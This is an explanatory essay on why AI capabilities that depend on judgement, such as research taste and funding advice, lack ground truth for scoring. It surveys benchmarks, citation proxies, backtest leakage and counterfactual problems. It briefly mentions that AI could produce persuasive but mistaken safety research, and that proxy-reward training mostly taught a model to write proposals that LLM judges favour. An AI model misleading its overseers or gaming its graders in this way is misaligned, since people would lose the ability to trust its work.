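# Why AI capabilities that depend on judgement often have no ground truth to be scored against

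## What ground truth does for a test, and four ways it can be missing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks work like a school exam with an answer key. Each question has an answer that the examiners know is right, and a system's score is the share of questions on which its output matches the key. This method works well for arithmetic, factual questions and much of programming. It works poorly for choosing a research direction, advising on strategy or assessing an argument, because nobody has a right answer to put in the key.

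An answer key ordinarily holds the *ground truth*: the correct answer or real outcome that examiners compare with an output, fixed independently of the system under test. For a forecast of rain, the ground truth is whether rain fell. Work that depends on judgement often lacks ground truth, for four different reasons: the outcome may come years later, there may be no way to see what the other choice would have led to, experts may disagree about quality, or checking the work may take as much effort as doing it.

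### From output to score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. Write x₁ to xₙ for a system's outputs on n questions, g₁ to gₙ for the true answers, and m for a metric that gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Then

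score = (m(x₁, g₁) + … + m(xₙ, gₙ)) / n.

The outputs take little effort to produce and a computer can do the adding, so the test depends on the g's. If somebody fixed them in advance, anyone can repeat the test and get a comparable number, and the examiner's opinion of the system doesn't affect the score. Ground truth also allows a system to outscore the people who test it. If a program forecasts rain better than every meteorologist, comparing its forecasts with the recorded rainfall will show this. If the meteorologists' opinions were the standard, the program would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

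An answer key can differ from the ground truth even in an ordinary quiz. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, for years the usual test of a model's general knowledge, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

When examiners have no ground truth, they use substitutes. An *expert label* is a qualified person's verdict, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan in place of a biopsy, and it misleads when the expert is wrong. A *proxy* is something measurable that researchers score because they cannot score the thing of interest. For example, they may count a paper's citations in place of judging its importance, and the count can mislead even when it is accurate. Examiners may also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an output, or use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades in place of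 a person. Neither provides ground truth, because the criteria and the verdicts still need to be checked against something.

A score's *reliability* is how far repeated or independent measurements agree, and its *validity* is how far it measures what it claims to measure. An examiner who marked essays by counting words would be perfectly reliable, but the marks would have almost no validity as a measure of argument. When people do the grading, researchers usually check reliability through *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often independent raters give the same verdict on the same item. Bean and colleagues checked their own review this way. Reviewers read a random 46 of the articles twice, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate agreement for specialists answering multiple-choice questions about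 published papers, so the review's percentages should be read with some caution.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

A capability is judgement-heavy when using it well mostly means weighing considerations without an agreed procedure. Such a capability can still have ground truth. Choosing a chess move can take a great deal of judgement, but the game ends within hours with a clear result. The capabilities that are hard to test need judgement and also give the examiner no result to score against.

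Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), proposed a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that many people in the field now use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) develops the distinction as a spectrum and argues that AI systems could produce persuasive but mistaken safety research. For tasks at the crisp end, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, the criteria are clear, people can verify success, and experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

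A fuzzy task can still be tested. Hardly anyone can state precisely what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people label buses easily, so a benchmark of bus pictures works well. Problems arise with what Bowkis and colleagues call a *hard-to-supervise task*, a fuzzy task on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. If experts erred at random, an examiner could average the judgements of many experts to cancel the errors, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the experts share. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have marked down anyone who doubted the aether, and a larger panel would have done the same with more confidence.

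The example also shows why the category is hard to apply. We can call those physicists wrong because experiment and relativity theory later gave us something to check them against. Without such a check, an outsider cannot directly tell a sound consensus from a flawed one. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks. The history of science makes that plausible, although it cannot show how often today's experts are wrong.

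A single job can also have both crisp and fuzzy parts. A reader's comment on *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) points out that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy choices about how to structure the code, what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. An automatic test at the end checks whether the code works but covers few of these choices.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, by the LessWrong user rohuang, uses "fuzzy" more broadly than the definition above. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been reached. A four-hundred-page mathematical proof is crisp in Leike's sense but may still take specialists a year to check. *Verification cost*, the expert time or money needed to establish whether an output is good, is best kept separate from fuzziness, because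 spending money can reduce verification cost but often doesn't make a task less fuzzy.

### One piece of advice, unscored four times over

Suppose a laboratory has money for one of two projects and gives both proposals to a model. Project A would try an untested method that might open a new line of work. Project B would improve a method the laboratory already relies on. The model recommends A, the laboratory funds A, and an examiner wants to score the advice.

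The first obstacle is delay. Project A may run for three years, and its influence on the field may take ten to appear, by which time the laboratory will have replaced the model several times. Even if the examiner waits, the results will only show how A turned out. The examiner also needs the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened had the laboratory chosen B. Whether a modest success for A supports the model's advice depends on whether B would have done better, and nobody ran B. The examiner could instead ask five senior scientists, but suppose three prefer A and two prefer B. One of them may have misread a proposal, while another may have read both correctly and care more about dependable progress than about new fields. Finally, the examiner could investigate thoroughly by reading the literature behind both proposals, repeating the pilot experiments and estimating the odds of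 each. But the laboratory hoped to avoid this work by asking a model, and an examiner would have time to do it for only a few items.

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, describes a test very close to this example. A range of models read 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and had to identify which one in each pair was preferred by experienced safety researchers. The test uses preferences because much of this research concerns the risks of future systems, and no ground truth about those exists yet. The preferences are expert labels in the strict sense. A high score would show that a model can predict the researchers' choices, which could be useful, but the test has no data on whether the preferred projects would have turned out better.

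### Unknown, out of reach, or not there at all

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said he wanted to solve a problem where "the ground truth is out there somewhere" but researchers usually do not get it. He added that these tasks might not have one correct answer. Both descriptions are apt, but they cannot both be true of the same task in the same respect, and much confusion about testing judgement comes from conflating them.

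Some facts exist, or will exist, but are not known yet. For example, anyone who can wait long enough will find out whether project A delivers a working method.

Other facts are settled but still out of reach. One is what project B would have produced, which no amount of money can reveal once the funding has gone to A. (If luck plays a large part in research, this fact may be a probability distribution over possible results, which is even harder to check from one history.) Another is whether a long technical analysis in the proposal contains a mistake. Money can help here, because enough expert hours would reveal any mistake, but the examiner may not have them.

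Some questions may also have no single fact to score against. Even if the five scientists agreed on every prediction, including the odds that A succeeds and the size of the improvement B would bring, they could still disagree on whether a small chance of a new field is worth more than a dependable gain. More information would not settle the disagreement, since they already share all of it.

Experts can disagree because some are mistaken about a fact that exists, or because they apply different standards and no further fact would decide between them. Disagreement alone does not show an examiner which is the case. An examiner who mistakes a difference in standards for a factual error will keep hiring experts to find an answer that does not exist. The reverse mistake is at least as tempting, because it lets a careless panel excuse its errors as a matter of taste. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*,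 a post on the forum LessWrong, likens sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks which are merely expensive to verify deserve their own class, since AI will probably take them over much sooner than the other hard-to-verify tasks.

### Wicked problems

Planners met these difficulties long before anyone tested language models. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber argued that scientific method had worked badly in social policy because science deals with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, where it is clear what would count as a solution and whether someone has found it. Policy problems are "wicked" and lack this clarity. Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, several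 of which anticipate the reasons given here.

One property of wicked problems is that a solution has no immediate and no ultimate test. This is a stronger form of the late outcome, because Rittel and Webber thought that a policy's consequences keep spreading and so can never be assessed in full. Two others, that every attempt is a one-shot operation and that every wicked problem is essentially unique, correspond to the missing counterfactual. A city cannot build a motorway to see how it works, then remove it and try the alternative on the same ground. Rittel and Webber also held that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and that the people entitled to judge them will differ according to their interests and values, which is a kind of expert disagreement that no further fact would settle.

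Verification cost has no real counterpart on the list. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, but that concerns the cost of doing the work rather than of checking the answer. Perhaps they left verification out because they thought no amount of spending could produce a definitive answer. Several of their remaining points, such as the claim that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, are about how hard it is to say what the problem is. These come closest to the unclear goal in rohuang's account of fuzziness.

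The comparison has limits. Rittel and Webber were writing about a pluralistic society with no objective definition of equity, and they concluded that social problems have no definitive answers. A laboratory choosing between A and B is better placed because a handful of people set its aims, it will face similar choices next year, and some of what it wants to know can be found out, but only late or at high expense.

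### Which tasks get into the benchmark

Benchmark builders have a strong reason to leave out whatever they cannot score. Rohuang applies this to HCAST, a set of software tasks that the evaluation organisation METR uses to estimate how long a job AI systems can complete. The set leaves out fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade, although long, real software projects contain many of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares the practice to searching under the streetlight, because researchers want to run their tests quickly and often, which confines them to clean, close-ended tasks. Lee expects the gap between the abilities people can measure and those they care about to widen as models take on work that lasts weeks, partly because employers already struggle to judge human workers on such jobs.

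Bean and colleagues' figures fit this account. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings appeared in 13.0% and LLM judges in 17.1%. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and one of their examples of such a task, writing a correct database query, is itself crisp. Their sample ends in 2024, and LLM judges have probably become more common since. The sample also includes only published benchmarks, not the tasks that builders considered and dropped, so it supports the selection effect but can't be used to measure its size.

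A benchmark that leaves tasks out overstates general ability only if systems do worse on the missing tasks. If 60% of the tasks in a job can be scored and a model succeeds on 80% of those, its benchmark score is 80%. If it succeeds on 40% of the other tasks, its true success rate over the whole job is 64%. If nobody can score the other tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

One reason to expect the lower half of that range is rohuang's point that models do best on tasks where they can check their own success, because such tasks also make good training material. The same property makes a task easy to benchmark. The evidence that models do worse elsewhere is thin, however. Rohuang calls it anecdotal, an impression that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand. Epoch AI points to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, on which a model had matched industry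 experts by early 2026 while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. That is suggestive, but firms may also adopt a capable tool slowly for reasons unrelated to how it was tested.

Long tasks with checkable goals measure judgement indirectly at best. According to rohuang, an agent that pursues an ambitious goal must set priorities and ration its resources, even when the goal is clear enough to check. Such tasks surely require judgement, but each yields one result for the whole effort, and an agent may succeed more because it works quickly and cheaply than because it chooses its priorities well.

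Even researchers who set out to study tasks that are hard to score can be drawn towards those that are easier to score. Leike reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and his best guess at the reason was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from reasoning. If so, the tasks they could study differed from the tasks they cared about. TASTE kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had reported strong confidence in the judgement and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This filter was reasonable, since a test needs labels that other researchers would mostly endorse. But it removed the pairs that looked about equally good, which are the ones on which a laboratory most needs advice.

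## Outcomes that arrive too late

The laboratory that funded project A will eventually find out how the project went, so some of the project's ground truth will exist. But an outcome arrives too late if an examiner can observe it only after the last date on which a score could still change a decision.

The date u depends on what the score is for. A ten-year-old result could help someone who wants to know whether language models in general give good research advice, but not a laboratory deciding which model to consult this year, because new models replace old ones quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven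 weeks. Five years is about 37 such stays. Seven weeks understates how long a score stays useful, because a model can still be useful after a rival overtakes it. But even a model that stayed in service for two years would have retired long before a five-year outcome arrived.

Evaluators have tried to work around the delay by testing AI systems on past cases with known outcomes, by scoring an early sign instead of the final outcome, and by asking similar questions that resolve sooner.

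### Replaying the past

In a backtest, an examiner gives the system a past case, asks for an answer as of that date, and compares the answer with what happened. The score is available at once, however long the outcome took. Economists routinely backtest statistical models, whose data they can cut off at any date. A language model is harder to cut off, because its training text runs up to a recent date, the training cutoff, and much of that text describes how past cases turned out.

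Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe how training data can reveal the outcome a model is asked to forecast. For example, a model might be asked to predict, as if it were early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. If the model's training cutoff is in 2024, its training text includes 2023 news about the events that settled the answer, so it can learn the outcome without having seen the question.

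Many forecasting systems use search, which can also leak outcomes. The usual safeguard is to show them only pages dated before the case, but hints can still get through. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-restricted search that returned an article on the mechanics of the US Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The article did not reveal the outcome, but its appearance in the search results was a hint.

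The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose an examiner in 2025 collects questions that someone could have asked in 2024 and keeps those with a known answer. "Will the company open a factory by 2030?" can have a known answer in 2025 only if the factory has already opened. Every such question in the set therefore has the answer yes, and a forecaster who noticed this could score well without knowing anything about the companies. *Pitfalls* recommends keeping only questions for which the examiner could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

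*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not work well, because language models cannot reliably tell when each part of their knowledge dates from. The paper proposes breaking a model's stated reasoning into single claims, tracing each claim to a date, and letting only claims that pass this check contribute to the answer. The check makes a model less accurate, especially on tasks that depend more on later information, which suggests that some of the original accuracy did not come from foresight. However, a model's stated reasoning can pass the check even when a partly remembered answer has influenced its prediction.

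A model's partial memory of an outcome can improve its forecasting score more than one might expect. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 without any memory of the outcome, and the event happens, for a score of 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the score by a share w(2 − w), so even w = 0.3 reduces it by 51%. Zhang and Stadie derive this on the assumption that leaked information always moves a forecast towards the truth.

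The formula also shows that leakage distorts a backtest most for research that surprised most people and then became famous. Leakage can remove a large loss only if the model would have forecast poorly without it, and the model's memory of a result is strong only if many people wrote about it. These cases would be the best test of judgement, since most people got them wrong at the time, but they are the ones a backtest is least able to use. For example, asking a current model whether the 2017 proposal for the transformer deserved support is not a useful test, because the model already knows that the design succeeded and is itself built on it.

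The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised an answer. The check still flagged four of the five, because they did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a crowd of human forecasters. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, since a model legitimately knows more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate leakage from recency and skill, however many questions the examiner adds.

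Evidence from outside the backtest can separate legitimate knowledge from memory of outcomes. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across the cutoff date, while memory of outcomes stops there, so a sudden jump in error at the cutoff is a sign of leakage. Alternatively, an examiner can compare the model with a related one that has an earlier cutoff and a similar pattern of fading knowledge. Both methods worked on pairs of models in which Zhang and Stadie had planted leaks. On commercial models, the methods detected one leak and found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Zhang and Stadie add that a null result can miss small effects, but their conclusion that backtests are worth keeping seems right for questions that resolve in weeks or months.

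Testing a model on past choices is much less reassuring when the outcome takes five years to arrive. Any choice whose five-year result is known today dates from 2021 or earlier. If the result came in before the model's training cutoff, it may be in the training data. If it came in after the cutoff, the training data probably still includes several years of progress reports, follow-up papers and early reactions, none of which the people making the choice had. Only a model whose training ended before the choice would lack this information too, and Zhang and Stadie point out that a reference model this old would be too outdated to represent the model under test.

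### Early signs of a late outcome

Medical researchers have a long history of scoring early signs. A trial that waits for deaths may take a decade, so researchers measure blood pressure or tumour size and treat the change as a stand-in. Such an early proxy is called a *surrogate*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition a surrogate must meet: once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the late outcome. With D for the choice, S for the surrogate and Y for the late outcome,

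P(Y | S, D) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate has to reflect the choice's whole effect on the late outcome. Correlation between the two is not enough, as a trial of heart drugs showed in the same year. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs suppressed them, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. The drugs affected survival in some way that the heartbeat record did not capture.

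A single early sign rarely captures every route by which a treatment affects the late outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang therefore proposed combining many early signs into a *surrogate index*, the late outcome predicted from all of them together, using older data in which both the early signs and the late outcomes are known. They tried it on a Californian job-training scheme, where employment figures from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. The method works only if Prentice's condition holds for the early signs taken together, and if early signs predict late outcomes in the new case as they did in the old data.

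An obvious surrogate for the laboratory's two projects is the number of citations each would receive in two years. Prentice's condition would then require that two projects with equal early citations have equal prospects, whether they try an untested method or improve a familiar one. This looks doubtful, because an improvement to a widely used method can be cited at once, while an untested method may have no users for years. If the two projects had equal early counts, those counts would probably understate project A's prospects.

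How much a merely correlated proxy loses can be worked out. Suppose the proxy and the late outcome are jointly normal across projects, with correlation r. For two projects drawn at random, the difference in proxy and the difference in outcome are also jointly normal with correlation r, and the probability that both differences have the same sign is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.5, arcsin(r) is π/6, so the proxy and the outcome rank the pair the same way about 67% of the time. A correlation of 0.8 gives about 80%, and agreement on 95% of pairs would require a correlation of nearly 0.99. Because only the order matters, the formula still holds for skewed quantities such as citation counts if rescaling them, for instance by taking logarithms, makes them normal.

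If the proxy and the late outcome correlate at r = 0.5, a model that foresaw every late outcome would score only 67% on a test marked by the proxy. A model that predicted the proxy perfectly would score 100% on that test but pick the better project only 67% of the time. A model that scores 83% on the proxy would pick the better project about 61% of the time (0.83 × 2/3 + 0.17 × 1/3) if its mistakes are unrelated to whether the proxy is misleading. The real figure could be higher or lower, and the proxy test cannot show which.

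### Citations as the answer key

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built the largest test of this kind. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and impact as the citations a paper can expect over its whole future. Future citations can't be counted yet, so they use the citations received so far. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they made about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. A model reads both titles and abstracts and has to pick the more cited paper. It sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25%, while one with arbitrary but consistent preferences would score 50%.

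They trained open models on these pairs by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct picks. The best model reached 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with no special training. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period of the training pairs, the trained model scored 83.1%. Memorised citation counts cannot account for all of the improvement, because it persisted when they kept only papers that appeared after the underlying models were released, which is a better defence against leakage than most backtests have.

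A paper from 2025 has had little time to collect citations, so the test uses its early citations as a proxy for its lifetime citations, which are themselves a proxy for its value. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers gain readers slowly and become highly influential later. The test counts such papers as the losers of their pairs, so a model that correctly picked one as the better paper would lose marks.

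In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to rely less on any one measure. Their answer key gives each of 300 papers, 50 from each of six disciplines, a score out of 100 that combines seven features. Citations carry 29.5% of the weight and journal prestige 15.3%. The rest goes to measures such as the breadth of the reference list and how far the paper breaks with earlier literature.

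The extra features add less independence than their number suggests, because Gao and colleagues weighted each one by how well it predicted a paper's citations and its journal. They derived the weights from 998 papers in quantum physics and applied them unchanged to medicine and finance. One feature, teamwork, has 10.1% of the weight and measures the number of authors and countries on the paper. In their data, a physics paper from 1998 scores 79 for disruptiveness and 14 for teamwork, and 46 overall. It's hard to see why a reader with good taste should mark a paper down for having few authors.

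SciTaste-Bench also shows how a test can avoid the wait for outcomes by using older papers. Most of its papers date from 2000 to 2020, long enough ago for their citation counts to have settled, and some versions of the test let the model query bibliographic databases. A model that does well can assess papers whose reception is already on record, which may help with a literature review, but forecasting the reception of new papers is a different task.

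### What the field did next

Other researchers use the papers that a community later publishes. These papers appear within months and record what researchers chose to work on.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026. They first compared which earlier papers the two sides cite. To compare ideas, they used one language model to summarise each document under five headings, including its problem, approach and research plan, and a second to decide which headings agree, with rarer agreements counting for more. Researchers in the same field don't often have the same idea either, so the scores are relative to how well the 2026 papers match one another.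 The models reached about 26% of this human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched the problems a community was working on far more often than its approaches.

Four of the six models came out in 2026 and could have been trained on some of the reference papers. The other two finished training before 2026, which rules out leakage, and they matched more human ideas (about 26% of the human level, against 14% for the newer four). Any leakage therefore gave the newer models no visible advantage.

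*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shortened the wait further. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 rounds. In each round, a model is given the earlier literature on a topic and proposes five ideas, and an LLM judge looks for matches among the papers of roughly the next four months. With the most successful way of condensing the literature, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of rounds. Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, had one in 95.4%.

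Li and colleagues suspected that the smaller model's forecasts were vaguer. They had a language model rate how general each forecast was, without showing it the later papers or which system had written the forecast. The Qwen2.5 forecasts were consistently broader. Across all the rated forecasts, the most general group found a match 40.6% of the time and the most specific group 20.5%. A broad forecast, such as that researchers will make language models more reliable, is easier to match. The smaller model's lead remained under a stricter definition of a match, but Li and colleagues explain that this does not correct for vagueness, and they leave open how much of the lead reflects foresight.

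They also describe publication as a delayed and incomplete record, and acknowledge that limiting what a model reads during the test does not undo what it read in training. When eight people judged matches between ideas and papers in an earlier version of the study, their inter-rater agreement was only 0.135, not far above the 0 expected by chance. With agreement this low, whether the field went on to pursue an idea is itself partly a matter of opinion.

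### Questions that resolve sooner

The remaining workaround keeps real outcomes and changes the question. Whether a method will matter in ten years takes ten years to learn, but whether it beats a rival on a standard test may take an afternoon. (It is also possible to score forecasters against one another before anything resolves, which avoids outcomes altogether.)

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses results from 724 public leaderboards in language processing to make 11,488 pairs of ideas. A model reads the research goal and descriptions of two methods, with names and results removed, and predicts which method scored higher. As in Tong and colleagues' test, it must be right whichever method is shown first. GPT-5 got 61.1%. A small model, with 8 billion parameters, got about 20% before training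 on the other pairs and 77.1% after.

The leaderboard records what happened, so this is ground truth in the full sense, and the result suggests that some of what researchers call intuition about methods can be learned from past results. But the test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years as the training pairs, so Mule and colleagues built a further test from leaderboards outside language processing, with results published in 2024 or later. Most versions of the trained model scored between 46% and 49% there, about the same as GPT-5 and close to the 50% expected from consistent but arbitrary preferences. The new test covered different fields and a later period, and it included close contests that the original had left out, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes. On a separate set of 1,750 pairs that other researchers had built, the best version scored 67.5%.

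Some of the learned skill also looks shallow. Nearly all the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, where newer methods usually win. One version came to justify its choices by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Preferring the newer method works well for leaderboards, but it cannot help a laboratory choose between two proposals written in the same week.

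The quick question also favours projects whose results can be measured soon. Project B, the improvement to a familiar method, could show a gain on an existing benchmark within months, while Project A might open a line of work for which no benchmark yet exists. A model selected for its skill at leaderboard questions could be excellent at judging projects like B and still be poor at judging projects like A.

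### Popularity and conformity

Many scientists would object that citations measure fame and later papers fashion. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) argue, citing earlier work on the science of science, that citation counts and journal decisions arrive years late and reflect author visibility, venue prestige and network effects more than the quality of research.

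Tong and colleagues reply partly by citing Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict. The comparison is strained, because citations come from everyone who publishes a paper, not only qualified judges, and are often made out of courtesy or convenience. Their empirical reply is stronger. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member and matched by subfield and quarter of publication, and another 245 pairs matched closely by topic. Training on citations still improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 points. It also raised accuracy at predicting reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 76.8% to 88.5%.

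So the model has learned more than a list of famous laboratories. Tong and colleagues concede that their controls do not remove every bias in citations. The controls can't exclude biases that the whole community shares, such as a liking for fashionable ideas, because reviewers belong to the same community as the people who cite. This matters less to a laboratory that wants to influence the field, since uptake is then close to the outcome itself, and a fashionable idea that many people build on has succeeded. For a laboratory that wants to find something true that others have overlooked, uptake may favour the wrong ideas.

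Conformity is a bigger concern for IdeaTaste, because a brilliant proposal scores nothing if nobody else thought of it. To test whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, Zhong and colleagues had eleven experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half of them model proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the papers, and unmatched proposals scored 26 points below. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker, not just different.

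That is a fair answer to the claim that matching measures only conformity, but the blinding was imperfect. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, and may have given lower ratings to writing they thought came from an AI. The papers also had an advantage no proposal could have, because their researchers had already done the work and could describe a plan that had succeeded. Projects that were abandoned produced no paper to compare against. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals trailed the papers by the same 11 points, so the extra weakness appears only in some ratings.

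The comparison between models is stronger evidence against matching. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. Matching may be informative about the average proposal, but on this evidence it does not rank models by the quality of their judgement.

Trehan and Chopra's alternative is to use the next steps that authors recommend at the end of their papers. They made 80 pairs from 19 recent machine-learning papers, each pairing an author's suggestion with a plausible one from a similar paper. Eight models chose the author's suggestion 45.0% to 67.5% of the time. Trehan and Chopra rightly do not treat the author's choice as objectively correct. A simple rule that picked whichever option used language closer to the paper would have agreed with the authors 80% of the time, more than any model. In a small pilot, human participants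 agreed with the authors 61% of the time. The test avoids the delay by scoring against an expert label, like the preferences in *TASTE*, instead of an outcome.

### From past cases to new ones

In a proxy test, the model predicts the proxy, and the proxy predicts the late outcome. The headline results of these benchmarks all concern the first prediction. Tong and colleagues' model keeps its accuracy on papers from a later year, which is good evidence that it can predict citations in a year it was not trained on. But a higher score on the test is not evidence about whether those citations will reflect lasting value.

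An examiner could check the second prediction on old cases, for example by comparing the early citations of papers from 2005 with what specialists now think those papers contributed. Citation counts suit this check better than language models do, because later events can't affect a count made in 2007. Such a check would support using the proxy for new papers to the extent that they resemble the old ones, which is the second condition of the surrogate index. That condition is most plausible for routine work in a settled field and least plausible for new fields or unfamiliar kinds of method, where there are few past cases to check.

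Using the proxy can also change what it means. Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas, with their citation-trained judge supplying the reward. Three other language models compared its proposals with those of its untrained version and preferred the trained model's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas. When the training was repeated with an ordinary language model that had not been trained on citations as the judge, the proposals still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over an even split therefore came from learning to write proposals that language models tend to pick. Early citations may have been a reliable sign when nobody was writing abstracts to score well with a citation predictor, but past data can't show how reliable they would be once people or models do.

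The cleanest way to learn whether a proxy predicts the eventual outcome is to record predictions now and wait. Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts before the papers they concern appear, and Zhong and colleagues run a public leaderboard that scores today's proposals against future publications. A laboratory could do the same with a model's funding advice, keeping the recommendation and the early signs until the five-year result arrives. By then the model will be obsolete and its score will be of little use, but the record will still show how well the early signs predicted the result. Examiners need to know this before trusting the same signs for the next model.

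## Outcomes with nothing to compare them to

Even after five years, when the laboratory knows how project A went, it will still not know how project B would have gone.

Statisticians describe this gap with *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be the result if the laboratory funds A, and Y(0) the result if it funds B instead. With D = 1 if the laboratory funds A and D = 0 if it funds B, the result that goes on record is

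Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The value of choosing A over B is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome under A minus the outcome under B. The laboratory sees only the outcome of the option it chooses, so no record ever contains both.

A rain forecast can be scored against the next day's weather. Scoring advice requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different choice, and waiting reveals only the first. Sometimes the second is obvious. When a mechanic restarts a machine that has stood idle for a month, people can safely assume it would have stayed idle otherwise. In research funding, corporate strategy or public policy, people rarely know what the alternative would have led to.

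### Selective labels

Organisations keep thousands of past decisions on file that could serve as test cases, but each decision also determined which outcomes anyone could record. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies this in bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. Researchers can learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases that defendant. If an algorithm would release defendants whom the judge jailed, there are no outcomes to score those choices against. The released defendants are also not a random sample, because a judge picked them.

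In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting the same difficulty while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small loans. If the algorithm rejected someone the loan officers had approved, he could check the repayment records to see whether that person had defaulted. But there was no repayment record for applicants the officers had refused, including those the algorithm would have approved. The data could therefore show whether the algorithm avoided bad loans, but not whether it found good borrowers the officers had missed.

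Research funding works the same way. Suppose a committee funds 20 of 100 proposals, and a model given the same files would have funded 20, including 8 that the committee chose. The success figures below are invented for illustration.

| Who would fund the proposal | Proposals | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|
| Committee and model | 8 | 5 succeeded |
| Committee only | 12 | 4 succeeded |
| Model only | 12 | None |
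| Neither | 68 | None |

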